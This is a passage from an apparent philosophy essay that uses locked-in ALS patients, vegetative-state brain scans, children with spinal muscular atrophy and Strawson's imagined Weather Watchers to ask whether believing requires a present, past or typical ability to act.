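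The failed attempts at communication also have more ordinary explanations. *Transition from the locked in to the completely locked in state* (2011) followed one patient until all muscle activity had gone. The patient's brain responses still showed signs of cognition, but communication through sight and touch had become impossible, so a visual interface was useless. Chaudhary and colleagues mention that ALS sometimes damages the frontal and temporal lobes, and that patients may have short attention spans and irregular sleep. *Habit learning and brain-machine interfaces (BMI)*, though sympathetic to the hypothesis, suggests only that thought may become extinct "at least partially". It proposes getting around the problem with Pavlovian conditioning, in which the brain learns to link two events and the patient doesn't need to produce a response that works.

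### The retracted study

In 2017 Ujwal Chaudhary, Birbaumer and others reported that four completely locked-in patients had answered yes-or-no questions. The team used near-infrared light to measure changes in blood oxygen in the brain, and trained a computer program to distinguish a silent "yes" from a silent "no". Birbaumer, quoted by Switzerland Global Enterprise, a trade promotion agency, said the results "overturn my own theory".

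Martin Spüler, then a computer scientist at Tübingen, reanalysed the published data and could not reproduce the findings. According to Scientific American, an expert commissioned by the German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the work, agreed with him. The DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* (2019) reports that the researchers had not filmed all of their examinations, as they had claimed. They had analysed individual patients' data only in summary form, and had left out a good deal of data without making this clear. The DFG's investigators also found a misrepresentation in a 2019 paper that defended the 2017 paper. The DFG barred Birbaumer from applying for its grants for five years and Chaudhary for three, and the University of Tübingen separately found misconduct. PLOS Biology retracted the 2017 paper in December 2019.

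Birbaumer took the DFG to court, and they settled in 2022. The settlement ended his sanctions on 1 January 2023. He agreed that the DFG had followed its rules, but the court never ruled on the alleged misconduct, and each side kept its own opinion of it. DFG (2022) objected to claims that the outcome had rehabilitated him. The DFG has not withdrawn its findings, and the paper remains retracted.

The DFG did not decide whether the four patients had been communicating. The retraction removes evidence against the extinction hypothesis but does not support it. Birbaumer's 2024 review still cites four completely paralysed patients who learned to answer yes and no through infrared measurements. These appear to be the same four patients, and their results should not be counted as evidence.

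### A woman who kept answering

Okahara and colleagues worked with three people with late-stage ALS for 27 months. At the start, one of them, a 37-year-old woman, could answer with slight eye movements. Six weeks later she lost all movement, and two doctors independently judged her to be completely locked in. For each session the team taped her eyes open and placed a flickering light to one side of her gaze. Such a light produces a matching rhythm at the back of the brain, which grows stronger when a person attends to the light, even without looking straight at it. The team asked her either to attend to the light or to ignore it for 30 seconds. She did as they asked in 79% of trials, against 50% expected by chance, and scored clearly above chance in 27 of 40 sessions.

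Her family wanted to ask her questions, but single answers seemed unreliable. When they asked her to choose a Father's Day present, with a box of beer as one option, the team repeated the question over nine trials and got nine consistent answers. To choose, she had to understand the options, remember that attending meant yes, and have some view about what her father should get. She died of a sudden heart arrhythmia nine days after using the system successfully.

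Silvoni and colleagues say that a single patient could disprove the extinction hypothesis by learning to control an interface after becoming completely locked in, if the patient had never controlled that interface before. The woman doesn't qualify because she had six weeks of practice while she could still move her eyes, so her intentions never went for long without having an effect.

### Spelling with a tone

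The patient in Chaudhary and colleagues' 2022 study comes much closer. Doctors diagnosed his ALS in 2015, when he was about 30, and by the end of that year he could neither walk nor speak. He spelled with an eye-tracker until August 2017, and then his family read his eye movements. Tonin and colleagues later gave him a system that detected very small eye movements through electrodes, but he could no longer use it after February 2019. Expecting to lose control of his eyes, he had asked for another way to communicate and used eye movements to consent to brain surgery while he still could.

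In March 2019 surgeons implanted two arrays of 64 electrodes in the patient's brain, one in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand and the other in the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements. The team asked him questions with known answers and told him to reply with his eyes as he used to, but they found no usable signal. The electrodes were working, because the firing of nearby brain cells changed when somebody else moved his fingers. But the cells showed no consistent response when he was asked to move his hand, tongue or feet, or to imagine moving them. After nearly three months of failure, Birbaumer began to wonder whether the extinction hypothesis was right after all.

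On day 86 the team tried a different method, in which a computer converted the firing rate of a few cells into a tone. The computer updated the tone four times a second, raising it when the cells fired faster and lowering it when they fired more slowly. The patient heard a target tone and tried to match it. He shifted the tone on his first attempt and first matched the target on day 98. Nobody could tell him how to do it, and according to Birbaumer the team just told him to try "thinking".

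From day 106 he used the tone to choose letters. A synthetic voice read out groups of letters, and then the letters in the group he had chosen. He accepted an option by holding the tone high, typically for half a second, and rejected it by holding the tone low. In the first three days he correctly spelled his own name, his wife's and his son's.

Over the next year he matched the target in 86.6% of the 5,700 practice trials that came just before spelling. The team let him spell only on days when he passed a test with the tone, usually by getting 80% right. He didn't pass on 28 of the 135 days. He tried to spell on the other 107 and produced intelligible text on 44 of them, at about one letter a minute. The team conceded to a reviewer in the *Peer Review File* that his control of the tone poorly predicted how well he would then spell.

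Many of his messages were about his care. He wanted his head higher when visitors came, gel on his eyes more often, and socks but no shirt at night. He asked for goulash soup and a beer through his feeding tube, and he asked to hear an album by the band Tool, played loud. He invited his four-year-old son to watch Disney's *Robin Hood* with him. He once told the engineers, "boys, it works so effortlessly", and he also made suggestions, including a way to save and edit whole phrases.

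Chaudhary and Birbaumer's record is a good reason to want another group to replicate the 2022 study. Three of the study's authors judged whether the patient's messages were intelligible, and some were so badly misspelled that his family or the experimenters had to agree on what they meant. But the longer messages don't depend much on anyone's judgement. With 30 options at each step, random choices would practically never produce a request for curry with potatoes, followed by bolognese. The 2017 study relied on statistics about yes-or-no answers, which are much easier to get wrong or report selectively. The 2022 study also reports how often the patient failed. It is reasonable to think he was really communicating, though he is only one patient.

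It is less certain that he was completely paralysed. A later analysis of his eye recordings found slight differences between "yes" and "no" even after he could no longer communicate with his eyes, though these appeared only over tens of trials and varied from session to session. The electrical signals were below 20 microvolts, roughly what a healthy eye produces by turning one degree. If such a small movement counts as motor output, he may have met the present-ability requirement all along. His case would then not be a counterexample to the requirement, but his belief that he has a son would depend on whether his eyes could still move by a fraction of a degree.

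Silvoni and colleagues, who include Birbaumer, conclude that the extinction hypothesis needs reformulating. The tone task was new to the patient, so he seems to pass their test. They note that he had been silent for only about four months and already knew the arrangement of letters. Birbaumer writes in one place that the extinction of thinking "does not take place", and in another that thinking may partly die out over several years without communication. The case is good evidence against the idea that thinking dies out within months, but it can't show what happens after years.

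### Following instructions in a scanner

Doctors usually know that a patient with ALS was thinking clearly before communication failed. After a severe head injury or a cardiac arrest, they have much less evidence. Some patients come out of a coma and open their eyes, but never follow an instruction or show any other sign of awareness. Doctors call this the vegetative state, and they often misdiagnose it. According to *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* (Séguin, Maby and colleagues, 2024), non-expert teams may give this diagnosis to up to 40% of minimally conscious patients.

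In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a road accident. They placed her in a functional MRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen across the brain, and asked her to imagine either playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house, for 30 seconds at a time. In healthy people, imagining tennis activates the supplementary motor area, while imagining the walk activates regions that deal with places, including the parahippocampal gyrus. The woman's brain responded in the same way.

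Some critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have set off the activity automatically. That seems unlikely, since the activity lasted the full half minute and stopped when the team told her to rest. Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues answered the objection better in 2010. They scanned 54 patients with disorders of consciousness and found five who could produce the right activity on request. They then asked one of the five, a man injured about five years earlier, six yes-or-no questions about his family, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. They told him to imagine tennis for one answer and his house for the other. The signal to reply was the same word each time, so the word could not explain why he produced one pattern for yes and another for no. He answered five questions correctly, and the scanner picked up almost no activity in reply to the sixth.

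In the largest study so far, published in 2024, Yelena Bodien and colleagues tested 353 patients at six centres with functional MRI, EEG or both. Of the 241 who did not respond to instructions at the bedside, 60 (about a quarter) followed them in their heads. Researchers call this cognitive motor dissociation. The patients had all reached specialist research centres, so the proportion among all unresponsive patients could be higher or lower.

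Bodien's team also tested 112 patients who did follow instructions at the bedside. Only 43 of them passed the hidden version, so the tests missed more than 60% of people known to understand instructions. Séguin and colleagues found something similar with an interface that played the word "yes" repeatedly in one ear and "no" in the other. To answer, a person attended to one ear and counted the slightly longer words. Healthy volunteers got 86% right on average. Of seven severely paralysed patients, all of whom could communicate in some other way, two got everything right and five did no better than chance, although all seven had shown in a rehearsal that they could pick out the longer words.

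A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a patient has no beliefs. To pass, a patient has to be awake, hear the instruction, understand it, remember it and concentrate for half a minute, usually several times over, and failing at any of these gives the same negative result. Belief requires far less, since someone who can't imagine a tennis match for 30 seconds may still believe that the room is cold. If the positive results are sound, the quarter of patients who passed in Bodien's study is better read as a minimum for the share who had beliefs.

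### What was there before the device

A sceptic could accept all of these results and still say that the silent patients had only stored information, as a defender of the present-ability requirement could say of Smith. On this view, the interface restored the ALS patient's beliefs by giving him the output he lacked, rather than revealing beliefs he already had.

The reply for the paralysed volunteers applies here too. The ALS patient's beliefs about which note the team wanted guided his efforts before he had any output. Monti's patient had to understand that imagining tennis meant one answer and imagining the house meant another before the scan could show anything useful.

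In the months that followed, the ALS patient could use the interface only while the computer was connected and his control was good enough. It is far simpler to say that he believed throughout that he had a son, and could only sometimes spell it out, than to say that he needed the interface in order to believe it. The sceptic's view has the odd consequence that he lost this belief whenever the computer was disconnected, and didn't regain it on the 28 days when he couldn't pass the tone test.

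Most of what he spelled was about things he had known before he fell silent or learned after he could spell, and none of his published messages clearly concerns something he could have learned only during the four silent months. A question about those months would have been a useful test. Davinia Fernández-Espejo and Owen came close to such a test in 2013 with another patient, who had been in a vegetative state for 12 years. In the scanner he correctly answered questions about the current year and the name of a carer he had first met after his accident. He had apparently formed these beliefs during years when nobody could detect any response from him. His answers, and those of Monti's patient, are also evidence against the suggestion that goal-directed thinking dies out over several years, although a brain injury is a different condition from ALS.

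For a dispositionalist, the implant is about as close as medicine gets to taking the glass out of its packing. After the surgeons bypassed his muscles, the patient began to ask for things, thank people and complain, much as one would expect of somebody who had been ready to do so all along. The comparison isn't perfect, because he needed 12 days of training before he could match the tone, whereas an unpacked glass can break without any training. But the training gave him a new way to express his beliefs by teaching him to control a tone, and he can't have learned his son's name or acquired a taste for goulash from that.

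Interpretationists have more trouble with him than with Tavalaro, because during his silent months he showed no behaviour that even an ideal observer could use. They can still count him as a believer if they let the ideal observer use electrodes, but the observer is then looking inside his head, as a representationalist would.

### Whether imagining is acting

Defenders of the present-ability requirement might respond that none of these patients was inactive. Imagining tennis on request resembles ordinary action in several ways: the patient starts when asked, keeps it up with some effort, stops when told to, and can do it well or badly. *Prostheses for the will* (2014) says that "the mental act of forming and executing an intention" moves the cursor in a brain-computer interface. If mental acts count, the woman in Owen's scanner met the requirement.

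However, imagining a movement differs from trying to make one. *A binary method for simple and accurate two-dimensional cursor control from EEG* (2009) notes that paralysed people try to move and fail, while people who imagine moving actively hold back. A healthy volunteer who imagines a backhand deliberately keeps the arm still. The paralysed volunteers who tried to look at a face completed every step of the attempt except the last. Owen's patient was imagining, and may not have attempted to move at all.

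The man with the implant couldn't change the tone by trying to move or by imagining movement, and nobody has reported what he did instead. *TechnoBrainBodies-in-Cultures* (2021) recounts that an earlier patient in Birbaumer's group described producing a "pressure in the brain" to select a letter and emptying his thoughts to reject one. He had learned this partly through reward and didn't fully understand how he did it. He still did it on purpose, just as cyclists ride on purpose though few can explain how they keep their balance. When the man with the implant asked for a beer, he meant to, and it was a request in every ordinary sense.

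We can therefore fairly call these things actions, but that doesn't help the requirement, which excludes imagining tennis for the same reason it excludes mental arithmetic. Counting the implant's output as action is more plausible, because the output changes what other people do. But the man in Monti's study had no such output in the five years before his scan, and he still knew his father's name.

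All of these people had also moved normally for years before they lost the ability to move. The tennis task depends on this, because the patient has to know what it is like to swing an arm at a ball. A person who had never moved might fail it for that reason alone, in which case the scan would not show whether they had beliefs.

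## People who have hardly moved since birth

Bauby and the other patients described so far may owe their beliefs to the years before they were paralysed. People with severe motor impairment since infancy are the best human test of whether belief depends on having once moved normally.

Most of the evidence comes from spinal muscular atrophy (SMA), an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells in the spinal cord that control the muscles. Children with type 1 fall ill before they are six months old, and without treatment they never sit unsupported. Children with type 2 fall ill between 6 and 18 months, and they can sit but not walk. Many other children with motor disabilities have brain damage, which could affect their thinking directly. It now looks doubtful that SMA spares the brain, at least in type 1, but doctors long believed that it did, so researchers treated it as an almost pure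 case of growing up without movement.

### Toddlers who never crawled

Sieratzki and Woll (2002), in *Toddling into language*, studied children with SMA aged 18 to 35 months. Woll (1999), in *motor impairment and language*, a summary posted to a mailing list, reports that there were ten children, all of whom used wheelchairs and could not stand unaided. The researchers used a standard checklist of early words and word forms, and compared the children's scores with age norms. Vocabulary was about average. Six of the ten scored above the 90th percentile for over-regularisation, which means applying a rule too widely, as in "goed" or "foots". A child who makes such mistakes has picked up a rule and is not just copying adults.

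Woll's summary suggests that these children "examine language in place of a world they cannot reach". Ten children are too few to establish that immobility speeds up the learning of grammar, but a serious delay would probably have been noticeable. The youngest scored slightly below average on vocabulary because they lacked words for moving about. They may also have lacked the concepts, or a child in a wheelchair may just have little reason to say "run".

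James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer tested what such children know about space. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) describes their experiments on children with type 2 disease who had never crawled, walked or driven a powered wheelchair. In the 2002 study, 12 children aged 21 to 36 months watched someone hide a small object under one of several cups on a tray. The experimenter turned the tray halfway round and then let the child search. The children did as well as healthy children of the same age.

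In the 2003 study *The C-not-B error*, 14 children with spinal muscular atrophy (SMA), whose average age was 29 months, did better at finding a hidden toy than 14 healthy children. The experimenter moved the toy out of sight among three hiding places, and the healthy children tended to search the last one. When the researchers changed the time between the hiding and the search in a second experiment, the healthy children did much better, so their earlier errors probably came from haste rather than a poorer understanding of where things go. The children with SMA had been slower to start reaching on the first trial but not on the second, so weakness alone can't explain the delay. They seem to have been paying closer attention.

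A third study, *Early locomotion and the development of spatial language*, compared 12 French children with type 2 SMA, 33 months old on average, with 12 healthy children. The two groups understood spatial words equally well. The children with SMA were better at producing them, especially "in front of" and "behind", which children usually find difficult.

A toddler who lifts the right cup after the tray has turned presumably believes that the toy is under it. These toddlers had formed such beliefs without ever having crossed a room by themselves, though they had sat up and reached for things, most of them from the usual age.

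### Children with type 1 disease

Type 1 is a harder test. Without help with breathing and feeding, these children usually die within a year. In *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children* (2021), Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues examined the records of 22 patients at a Milan clinic, aged 3 to 11, who had survived with such help but without any of the newer drugs. None had ever sat unsupported. Many standard tests require a child to point, draw or build something, so the examiner pointed to each picture in turn while the child signalled yes or no with the eyes, the eyebrows or a sound.

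On a pattern-completion test, the median IQ was 120 and the lowest was 100. Thirteen of the children also finished a grammar test, in which they chose the picture that matched a spoken sentence, and their median score was average for their age. Children who could move more spoke more clearly but did not reason better. The two oldest, aged 10 and 11, had no speech and scored 4 or less out of 64 on a movement scale designed for very weak infants, yet each had an IQ of 110.

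These scores probably overstate the abilities of children with type 1 disease as a whole. Zappa and colleagues had no comparison group and included only children who could signal yes and no and were not in respiratory failure. An examiner who does the pointing may also unintentionally give away answers. *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues, 2026) describes a less encouraging study in which 12 untreated children, about six years old on average, used an eye-tracker to match objects, colours, letters and numbers. They were slower and less accurate than healthy children. Still, a child has to understand a matching task to attempt it, even if they do it badly.

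Most of the Milan children had also moved normally, or nearly so, for a while. The first signs of disease appeared at 4.4 months on average. Only two of the 22 had shown signs at birth or in the first weeks, and those two had IQs of 120 and 110.

### Delays in treated children

Since 2016, drugs and a gene therapy that raise the level of the protein missing in SMA have kept many children with type 1 disease alive. Some of these children have delays in thinking or language. *Cognitive function in SMA patients with 2 or 3 SMN2 copies* (2024) reports that 11 of 20 treated children scored below the normal range. *Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2026) reports median scores of 85 for cognition and 80 for language in 32 treated children aged 18 to 30 months, against a norm of 100. Gómez-Andrés, Farrar and colleagues (2026) surveyed clinicians at 16 specialist centres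 in *285th ENMC international workshop*. The clinicians' estimates of the share of children with type 1 disease who had language, social or cognitive difficulties ranged from 10% to over 70%, with a median of about a third. The most common problem was late speech, and the children usually understood more than they could say.

These delays don't necessarily show that thinking needs movement. The treated children can move far more than the untreated children in Milan. On the same 64-point scale, the median was 51.5 in Biagi's group, compared with 13 for the more severely affected Milan children and 32 for the others. If immobility were the main cause of the delays, the Milan children should have done worse, but they did much better. The comparison is rough, because the two groups differed in age, took different tests and entered the studies by different routes, but it is a reason to look for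 other causes.

In the 2024 study, children who needed a ventilator or a feeding tube were more likely to have cognitive deficits. Many things could explain this. These children may have been short of oxygen, and they often spend long periods in hospital, away from other children. Weak muscles in the mouth and throat also make their speech late or unclear, whatever they are thinking.

Another problem is that some of the tests involve movement. Biagi and colleagues found that children with better hand skills scored higher on both cognition and language, while overall motor strength made no clear difference. They suggest that children learn by handling objects, which would mean that movement really contributes to learning. They also acknowledge that some of the cognitive tasks involve reaching for or handling things, though they point out that the scoring ignores how neatly the child does it.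 The language tasks include following simple directions, which can also take movement.

The missing protein may also affect the brain directly. In mice, a shortage of it disrupts the growth of new cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Gómez-Andrés and colleagues report unexpected language delays in some children who began treatment before they had symptoms and who have little or no motor impairment, so a lack of movement can't explain the delays. *Longitudinal developmental profile of newborns and toddlers treated for spinal muscular atrophy* compared seven children treated before symptoms with 11 treated after symptoms appeared. Six of the seven had average cognitive scores, whereas four of the 11 had low-average or abnormal ones. But early treatment may protect both the muscles and the brain, so this comparison can't separate their effects on thinking.

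Gnazzo and colleagues sort the possible explanations into effects on the brain, tests that require movement, and a restricted environment. Only the last relates to a history of movement, and it includes loneliness and hospital stays as well as the inability to explore.

### People born without arms

People born without arms offer a narrower test with fewer medical complications. According to motor theories of action recognition, we recognise what other people are doing by covertly imitating it in our motor system. If so, someone who has never had arms should have trouble recognising a wave, because they cannot imitate it in this way.

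Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this prediction in 2016 and found that people born without upper limbs understood other people's arm and hand actions normally. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* summarises this work and related studies, in which such people were as accurate and as fast as anyone else. It also reports that people can be born with facial paralysis and still recognise facial expressions efficiently. Pistoia's locked-in patients had difficulty with negative expressions, but perhaps because of their strokes rather than their motionless faces.

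A follow-up study, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, found that people born without upper limbs again recognised mimed hand actions as efficiently as other people, but were at a disadvantage when conditions were poor. Having moved one's own arms therefore seems helpful but not necessary for recognising arm movements. All of these people could move in many other ways, so the findings concern what they understand about arms, not whether they have beliefs.

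### Kittens and crawling babies

The best-known evidence that movement matters comes from a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from sessions in a lighted carousel. In each pair, one kitten could walk around in a harness attached to one end of a bar. The other rode in a small gondola at the opposite end, and the bar carried it through the same motion whenever the first kitten walked. Both saw much the same things, but only the first kitten changed its view by walking.

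Held and Hein then gave the kittens three tests. A normal kitten stretches out its paws when lowered towards a table, blinks when an object comes at its face, and steps down on the shallow side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over a shallow drop on one side and a deep one on the other. Only the kittens that had walked did all of this. After two days running free in a lighted room, the passengers could also place their paws by sight and avoid the deep side.

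This quick recovery suggests that the ride did the passengers no lasting harm. It is less clear what they had lacked. A kitten that doesn't put out its paws may not see that the table is near, or it may see the table but not have learned to aim a paw by sight. A test that requires a movement can't easily distinguish between these two possibilities. The passengers had also spent many hours watching a scene that changed when another animal walked, regardless of what they did, and they may have learned to ignore it.

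The children in Milan could move their eyes throughout. Hein later considered whether all other visually guided movement depends on eye movements. If it does, the children had kept the most important kind of movement.

The evidence from human babies is mostly about crawling. Joseph Campos and colleagues reviewed it in 2000, and many of the same researchers updated the review in *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013). In a typical experiment, a baby finds a toy several times in one place, then watches an adult hide it in another. Young babies often keep searching in the old place. Rosanne Kermoian and Campos tested this with eight-and-a-half-month-olds. Of those who had been crawling on hands and knees or using a wheeled walker for at least nine weeks, 76% searched in the new place after a three-second delay, compared with 13% of those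 who could not yet move around on their own.

Babies who dragged themselves along on their bellies did no better at finding hidden objects than babies who couldn't crawl at all, possibly because the effort took up all their attention. Seven infants with spina bifida, a defect of the spine that delays crawling, found a hidden toy in 14% of trials before they could crawl and 64% afterwards. They had started crawling between 8.5 and 13.5 months, so age alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. But some other change in the brain could have caused both the crawling and the better searching, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that nobody had yet shown that crawling causes the improvement.

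Researchers have better evidence about the fear of heights. They randomly chose some babies who couldn't crawl to drive a small powered cart by pulling on a joystick. When the babies were later lowered over the deep side of a visual cliff, the drivers' heart rates rose more than the other babies' did. Moving themselves around seems to have made the drivers warier, even though they didn't use their legs to do it.

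These findings conflict with Rivière and Lécuyer's less than one might expect. Bai and Bertenthal hid a toy under one of two cups in front of babies about eight months old, then moved each baby to the other side of the table. Those who crawled on hands and knees found the toy 72% of the time on the first trial, compared with 25% for those who couldn't crawl. When the experimenters turned the table instead, the groups did equally well. Rivière and Lécuyer turned the tray in their 2002 study, so they may have used the version of the task in which crawling makes no difference. Their toddlers were also nearly two years older than these babies, which gave them time to catch up in other ways.

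### What movement contributes

A history of movement could speed up learning, make certain concepts possible, or make any belief possible at all. The data on the kittens and the crawling babies mostly concern the speed of learning, though people sometimes cite them as evidence for the last possibility.

There is a good case that moving around by themselves helps children become wary of heights sooner, and a plausible one that it helps them learn to find hidden toys. The benefit may come more from controlling where they go than from using their muscles. In a study that Anderson and colleagues describe, children aged four to six explored a large room and then had to find objects in it. Those who had walked around freely did well, as did those who had sat in a wheelchair and told an adult where to push it. Children did worse if an adult had led or pushed them around without consulting them.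 Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière note that young children with SMA are skilled at getting their carers to act for them. A girl who asks for the ball behind the chair and sees someone fetch it may learn much of what she would have learned by crawling there.

It is harder to argue that particular concepts require movement. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière conclude that locomotion is neither sufficient nor necessary for developing spatial skills, and children who had never crawled were ahead of their age group in using "behind". Concepts closer to the experience of moving, such as effort or heaviness, might require it, but none of these studies tested them. Even a child who could not fully grasp heaviness could still believe that it was raining.

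The data don't test the claim that belief of any kind requires a history of movement, because all of these children look, cry or vocalise. Looking changes what a baby sees, and crying brings somebody. A child who answers questions with her eyebrows can also act now, as Bauby could, so she meets the requirement of present ability as well as that of past ability.

The children's cases show that Bauby did not need decades of ordinary activity to have beliefs. Someone who wants to keep the past-ability requirement can point to glances and cries, and say that infants form their first beliefs by learning what these achieve. That may be true, but it makes the requirement very easy to meet. It is also hard to see why a six-year-old's belief that it is raining should depend on having glanced at a lamp at two months old.

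The comparison between paralysis and a packed glass fits these children less well than it fits Bauby. If a cure had restored his muscles, he could have fetched his umbrella more or less as before, whereas a girl who has never stood would first have to learn to walk. A dispositionalist can still point to dispositions she already has, such as to ask for the umbrella, look towards the window and be surprised by a dry street. These are enough for Schwitzgebel's account, and probably for Stalnaker's, since asking is a good way to get what one wants.

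A child born without control of any muscle, even those of the eyes, would be a real test of the past-ability requirement. None of these studies includes such a child, and it would be hard to find out what she believed. With an implant like the ALS patient's, she would have to learn for the first time that something she did could make a difference.

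## Strawson's Weather Watchers, who think but cannot act

A child born without control of any muscle would still meet the typical-kind requirement, because most humans act on what they believe. To test that requirement, we need believers whose whole kind never acts. Nobody knows of such a kind, so philosophers have invented examples. The best known are Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, who cannot act. Hilary Putnam had earlier imagined a people who could act but hid what they felt.

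### Putnam's super-spartans

Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, argued against logical behaviourism, the theory that statements about minds are really statements about actual and possible behaviour. By then few philosophers thought "he is in pain" could be translated into a list of winces and groans, but many still thought the meaning of the word "pain" guaranteed some link with behaviour, for instance that people in pain normally wince. Putnam denied this weaker claim too. He compared pain to polio. Doctors first recognised polio by its symptoms, but they used the word for whatever normally caused those symptoms, so they could discover that someone with no symptoms had polio. Putnam thought pain is likewise a cause of wincing, so it can occur without its usual effects.

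The adults among Putnam's super-spartans have trained themselves, on principle and by great effort of will, never to wince, scream or sweat when they are in pain. If they mention their agony, they do so pleasantly. A behaviourist might reply that their children presumably still howl, so Putnam supposes that, after millions of years, babies are born speaking the language, knowing the multiplication table and sharing their parents' views on self-control. He then imagines one adult who adopts human ways and starts to wince, though he reports that his pains are no worse than before. Putnam thinks it would be absurd if we were entitled to say that the species feels pain only because this one adult winced.

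The last people in the series, the X-worlders, suppress even their talk of pain and pretend not to know the word. An X-worlder may think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family. Behaviourists were likely to object that nobody could distinguish such a person from someone who had no idea what pain was. Putnam replied that behaviour alone could not distinguish them, but that other evidence might. Suppose scientists learned to decode brain waves into people's unspoken thoughts, and the same code produced coherent English when applied to X-worlders. It would be silly to put that down to chance. Scanner studies of unresponsive patients rest on similar reasoning, since researchers judge a patient's scan by the patterns that healthy volunteers produce.

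The X-worlders are a weaker counterexample than they first appear. They feel the urge to scream and hold it back, so anyone who thinks that pain is partly a disposition to scream can say that willpower masks the disposition. Putnam also allows for worlds in which pain causes no responses at all, but the X-worlders don't live in one. They fit Stalnaker's definition well and pose no problem for theories that tie belief to action. They act like anyone else, and they keep quiet because they believe that a scream would shame their families.

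### Rooted to the ground

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the surface of their planet who have no capacity to act. They sense the weather, think about it, and care a good deal about how it will change, but they cannot behave in any way and have no disposition to. Unlike the X-worlders, they are not suppressing any behavior, and they have not lost the use of their muscles through injury. If eye movement counts as motor output, we should suppose that their eyes are fixed too.

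A Watcher might see dark cloud building over the hills, remember that similar cloud brought hail last time, and expect hail again. It might hope to be wrong, then feel relieved when the cloud passes to the north, all without any outward sign that an observer could notice.

Strawson uses "action" to mean overt, public behaviour. Milligan (2007) explains in *Whimsical Desires* that this excludes mental arithmetic. He also explains that Strawson calls it "neobehaviourism" to treat desires as inseparable from dispositions to act in this public sense. Strawson means the word as an accusation, because he thinks philosophers who would never call themselves behaviourists have kept behaviourism's main assumption. He calls his alternative "naturalized Cartesianism", which combines the materialist view that the mind is wholly physical with the view that conscious experience is fully real.

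The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There could be Weather Watchers, beings with beliefs and desires about the weather but with no capacity or disposition to behave.
2. If believing or desiring something were, even in part, being disposed to behave in some way, then nothing could have beliefs or desires without having such dispositions.
3. So neither believing nor desiring is, even in part, being disposed to behave.

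The argument is valid, and it doesn't matter that the Watchers are imaginary. *Some objections to behaviorism*, a set of course notes, asks why Putnam thought a made-up case could show anything about people who are not super-spartans. The answer is that the theories under attack are about what pain or belief is, or what the words mean, so they have to hold in every possible case. The Watchers don't refute the weaker claim that human beliefs always come with dispositions to act. But if the first premise is true, all three requirements are false, because a Watcher cannot act, never could, and has no relatives that can.

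Putnam reviewed *Mental Reality* and placed it among the books that one disagrees with "wholly or in large part" but still regards as a genuine contribution to philosophy.

### Whether the story assumes its conclusion

Strawson's argument depends on its first premise, that the Watchers have beliefs, and a critic can fairly say that he assumes this without arguing for it. A behaviourist would say that he has described creatures with sensations and inner pictures, and has then called some of the pictures beliefs.

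Putnam's general answer to this sort of complaint was that a story that sounds coherent can contain a hidden contradiction, but anyone who says it does ought to be able to produce one. He wrote that after some thirty years of talking about hidden absurdities, philosophers had neither a convincing example nor a way of detecting them beyond calling a claim untestable. This shifts the burden to the critic, though not entirely, because failing to find a contradiction in a story is poor evidence that the story is possible.

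The human cases give better support. Smith under curare, the ALS patient in his silent months and the children who had never crawled all appear to have had beliefs, and what they lacked seemed to have little to do with whether they believed anything. The Watchers are further from the ordinary case, because all of those people had brains that evolved to move a body and the Watchers have nothing of the kind. Anyone who accepts that these people had beliefs has some reason to accept that the Watchers do too, but could deny it without contradiction.

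The story is also persuasive in large part because the Watchers have experiences. It is hard to picture the creature that dreads hail and feels relieved without granting that it expected hail. Strawson would not object to this, since elsewhere in the book he defines a mental being as one capable of experience and holds that only such a being can believe anything. He acknowledges that he is "expounding an intuition, not offering an argument". A reader who doesn't share the intuition, and who suspects that belief and experience are separate, has less reason to trust his verdict on the Watchers.

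### Why the Watchers are not just paralysed

The most natural reply to Strawson is that the Watchers resemble the man at the window. A Watcher given legs would walk out of the hail, so it is already disposed to do so, and its lack of legs only masks the disposition.

Strawson answers by limiting triggering conditions, the conditions that make a disposition show itself. As Milligan puts it, they cannot include turning the thing into an agent. Without some such limit, things would have far too many dispositions. For example, Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*. A heap of the same chemicals that make up Milligan's body would also applaud if someone first organised it into Milligan, but nobody would say the heap is disposed to applaud.

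Paralysed people are still agents on Milligan's account, though incapacitated ones, unlike the Watchers, who have no capacity to try to act. Milligan holds that a person is disposed to act if, as they are now constituted, they would try to act under the right conditions, and paralysed people would. Whitham's volunteers, for instance, kept trying to move their eyes. Paralysed people are frustrated partly because they have dispositions that lead to no action.

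Nothing in the Watcher settles what it would do with legs, either. If they were connected to its brain in one way, it would walk out of the hail, and if they were connected in another, it would walk further in. Bauby, by contrast, had known how to stand up for forty years. Strawson uses a similar idea for another purpose when he imagines plugging a sleeping man's brain into a machine that turns its activity into a light show. Nobody would conclude that the brain activity had been about patterns of light. In the same way, the walking would come from the Watcher and its new wiring together, and the wiring would determine the direction.

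The objector could suppose that the Watcher has time to learn. It flails on its new legs for a month, finds out by trial and error which efforts move it where, and ends up under a rock whenever it hails. Its dislike of hail, which it had all along, guided the learning. Strawson would say that beforehand it had, at most, a disposition to form a disposition to shelter. Some commentators think this distinction is a quibble, and Milligan cites Michael Smith's *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998) as an example. Milligan replies that we rely on the distinction whenever we judge character. We think a man who is disposed to cruelty is corrupt, but one who could become disposed to it is at worst weak, and perhaps no weaker than everyone else.

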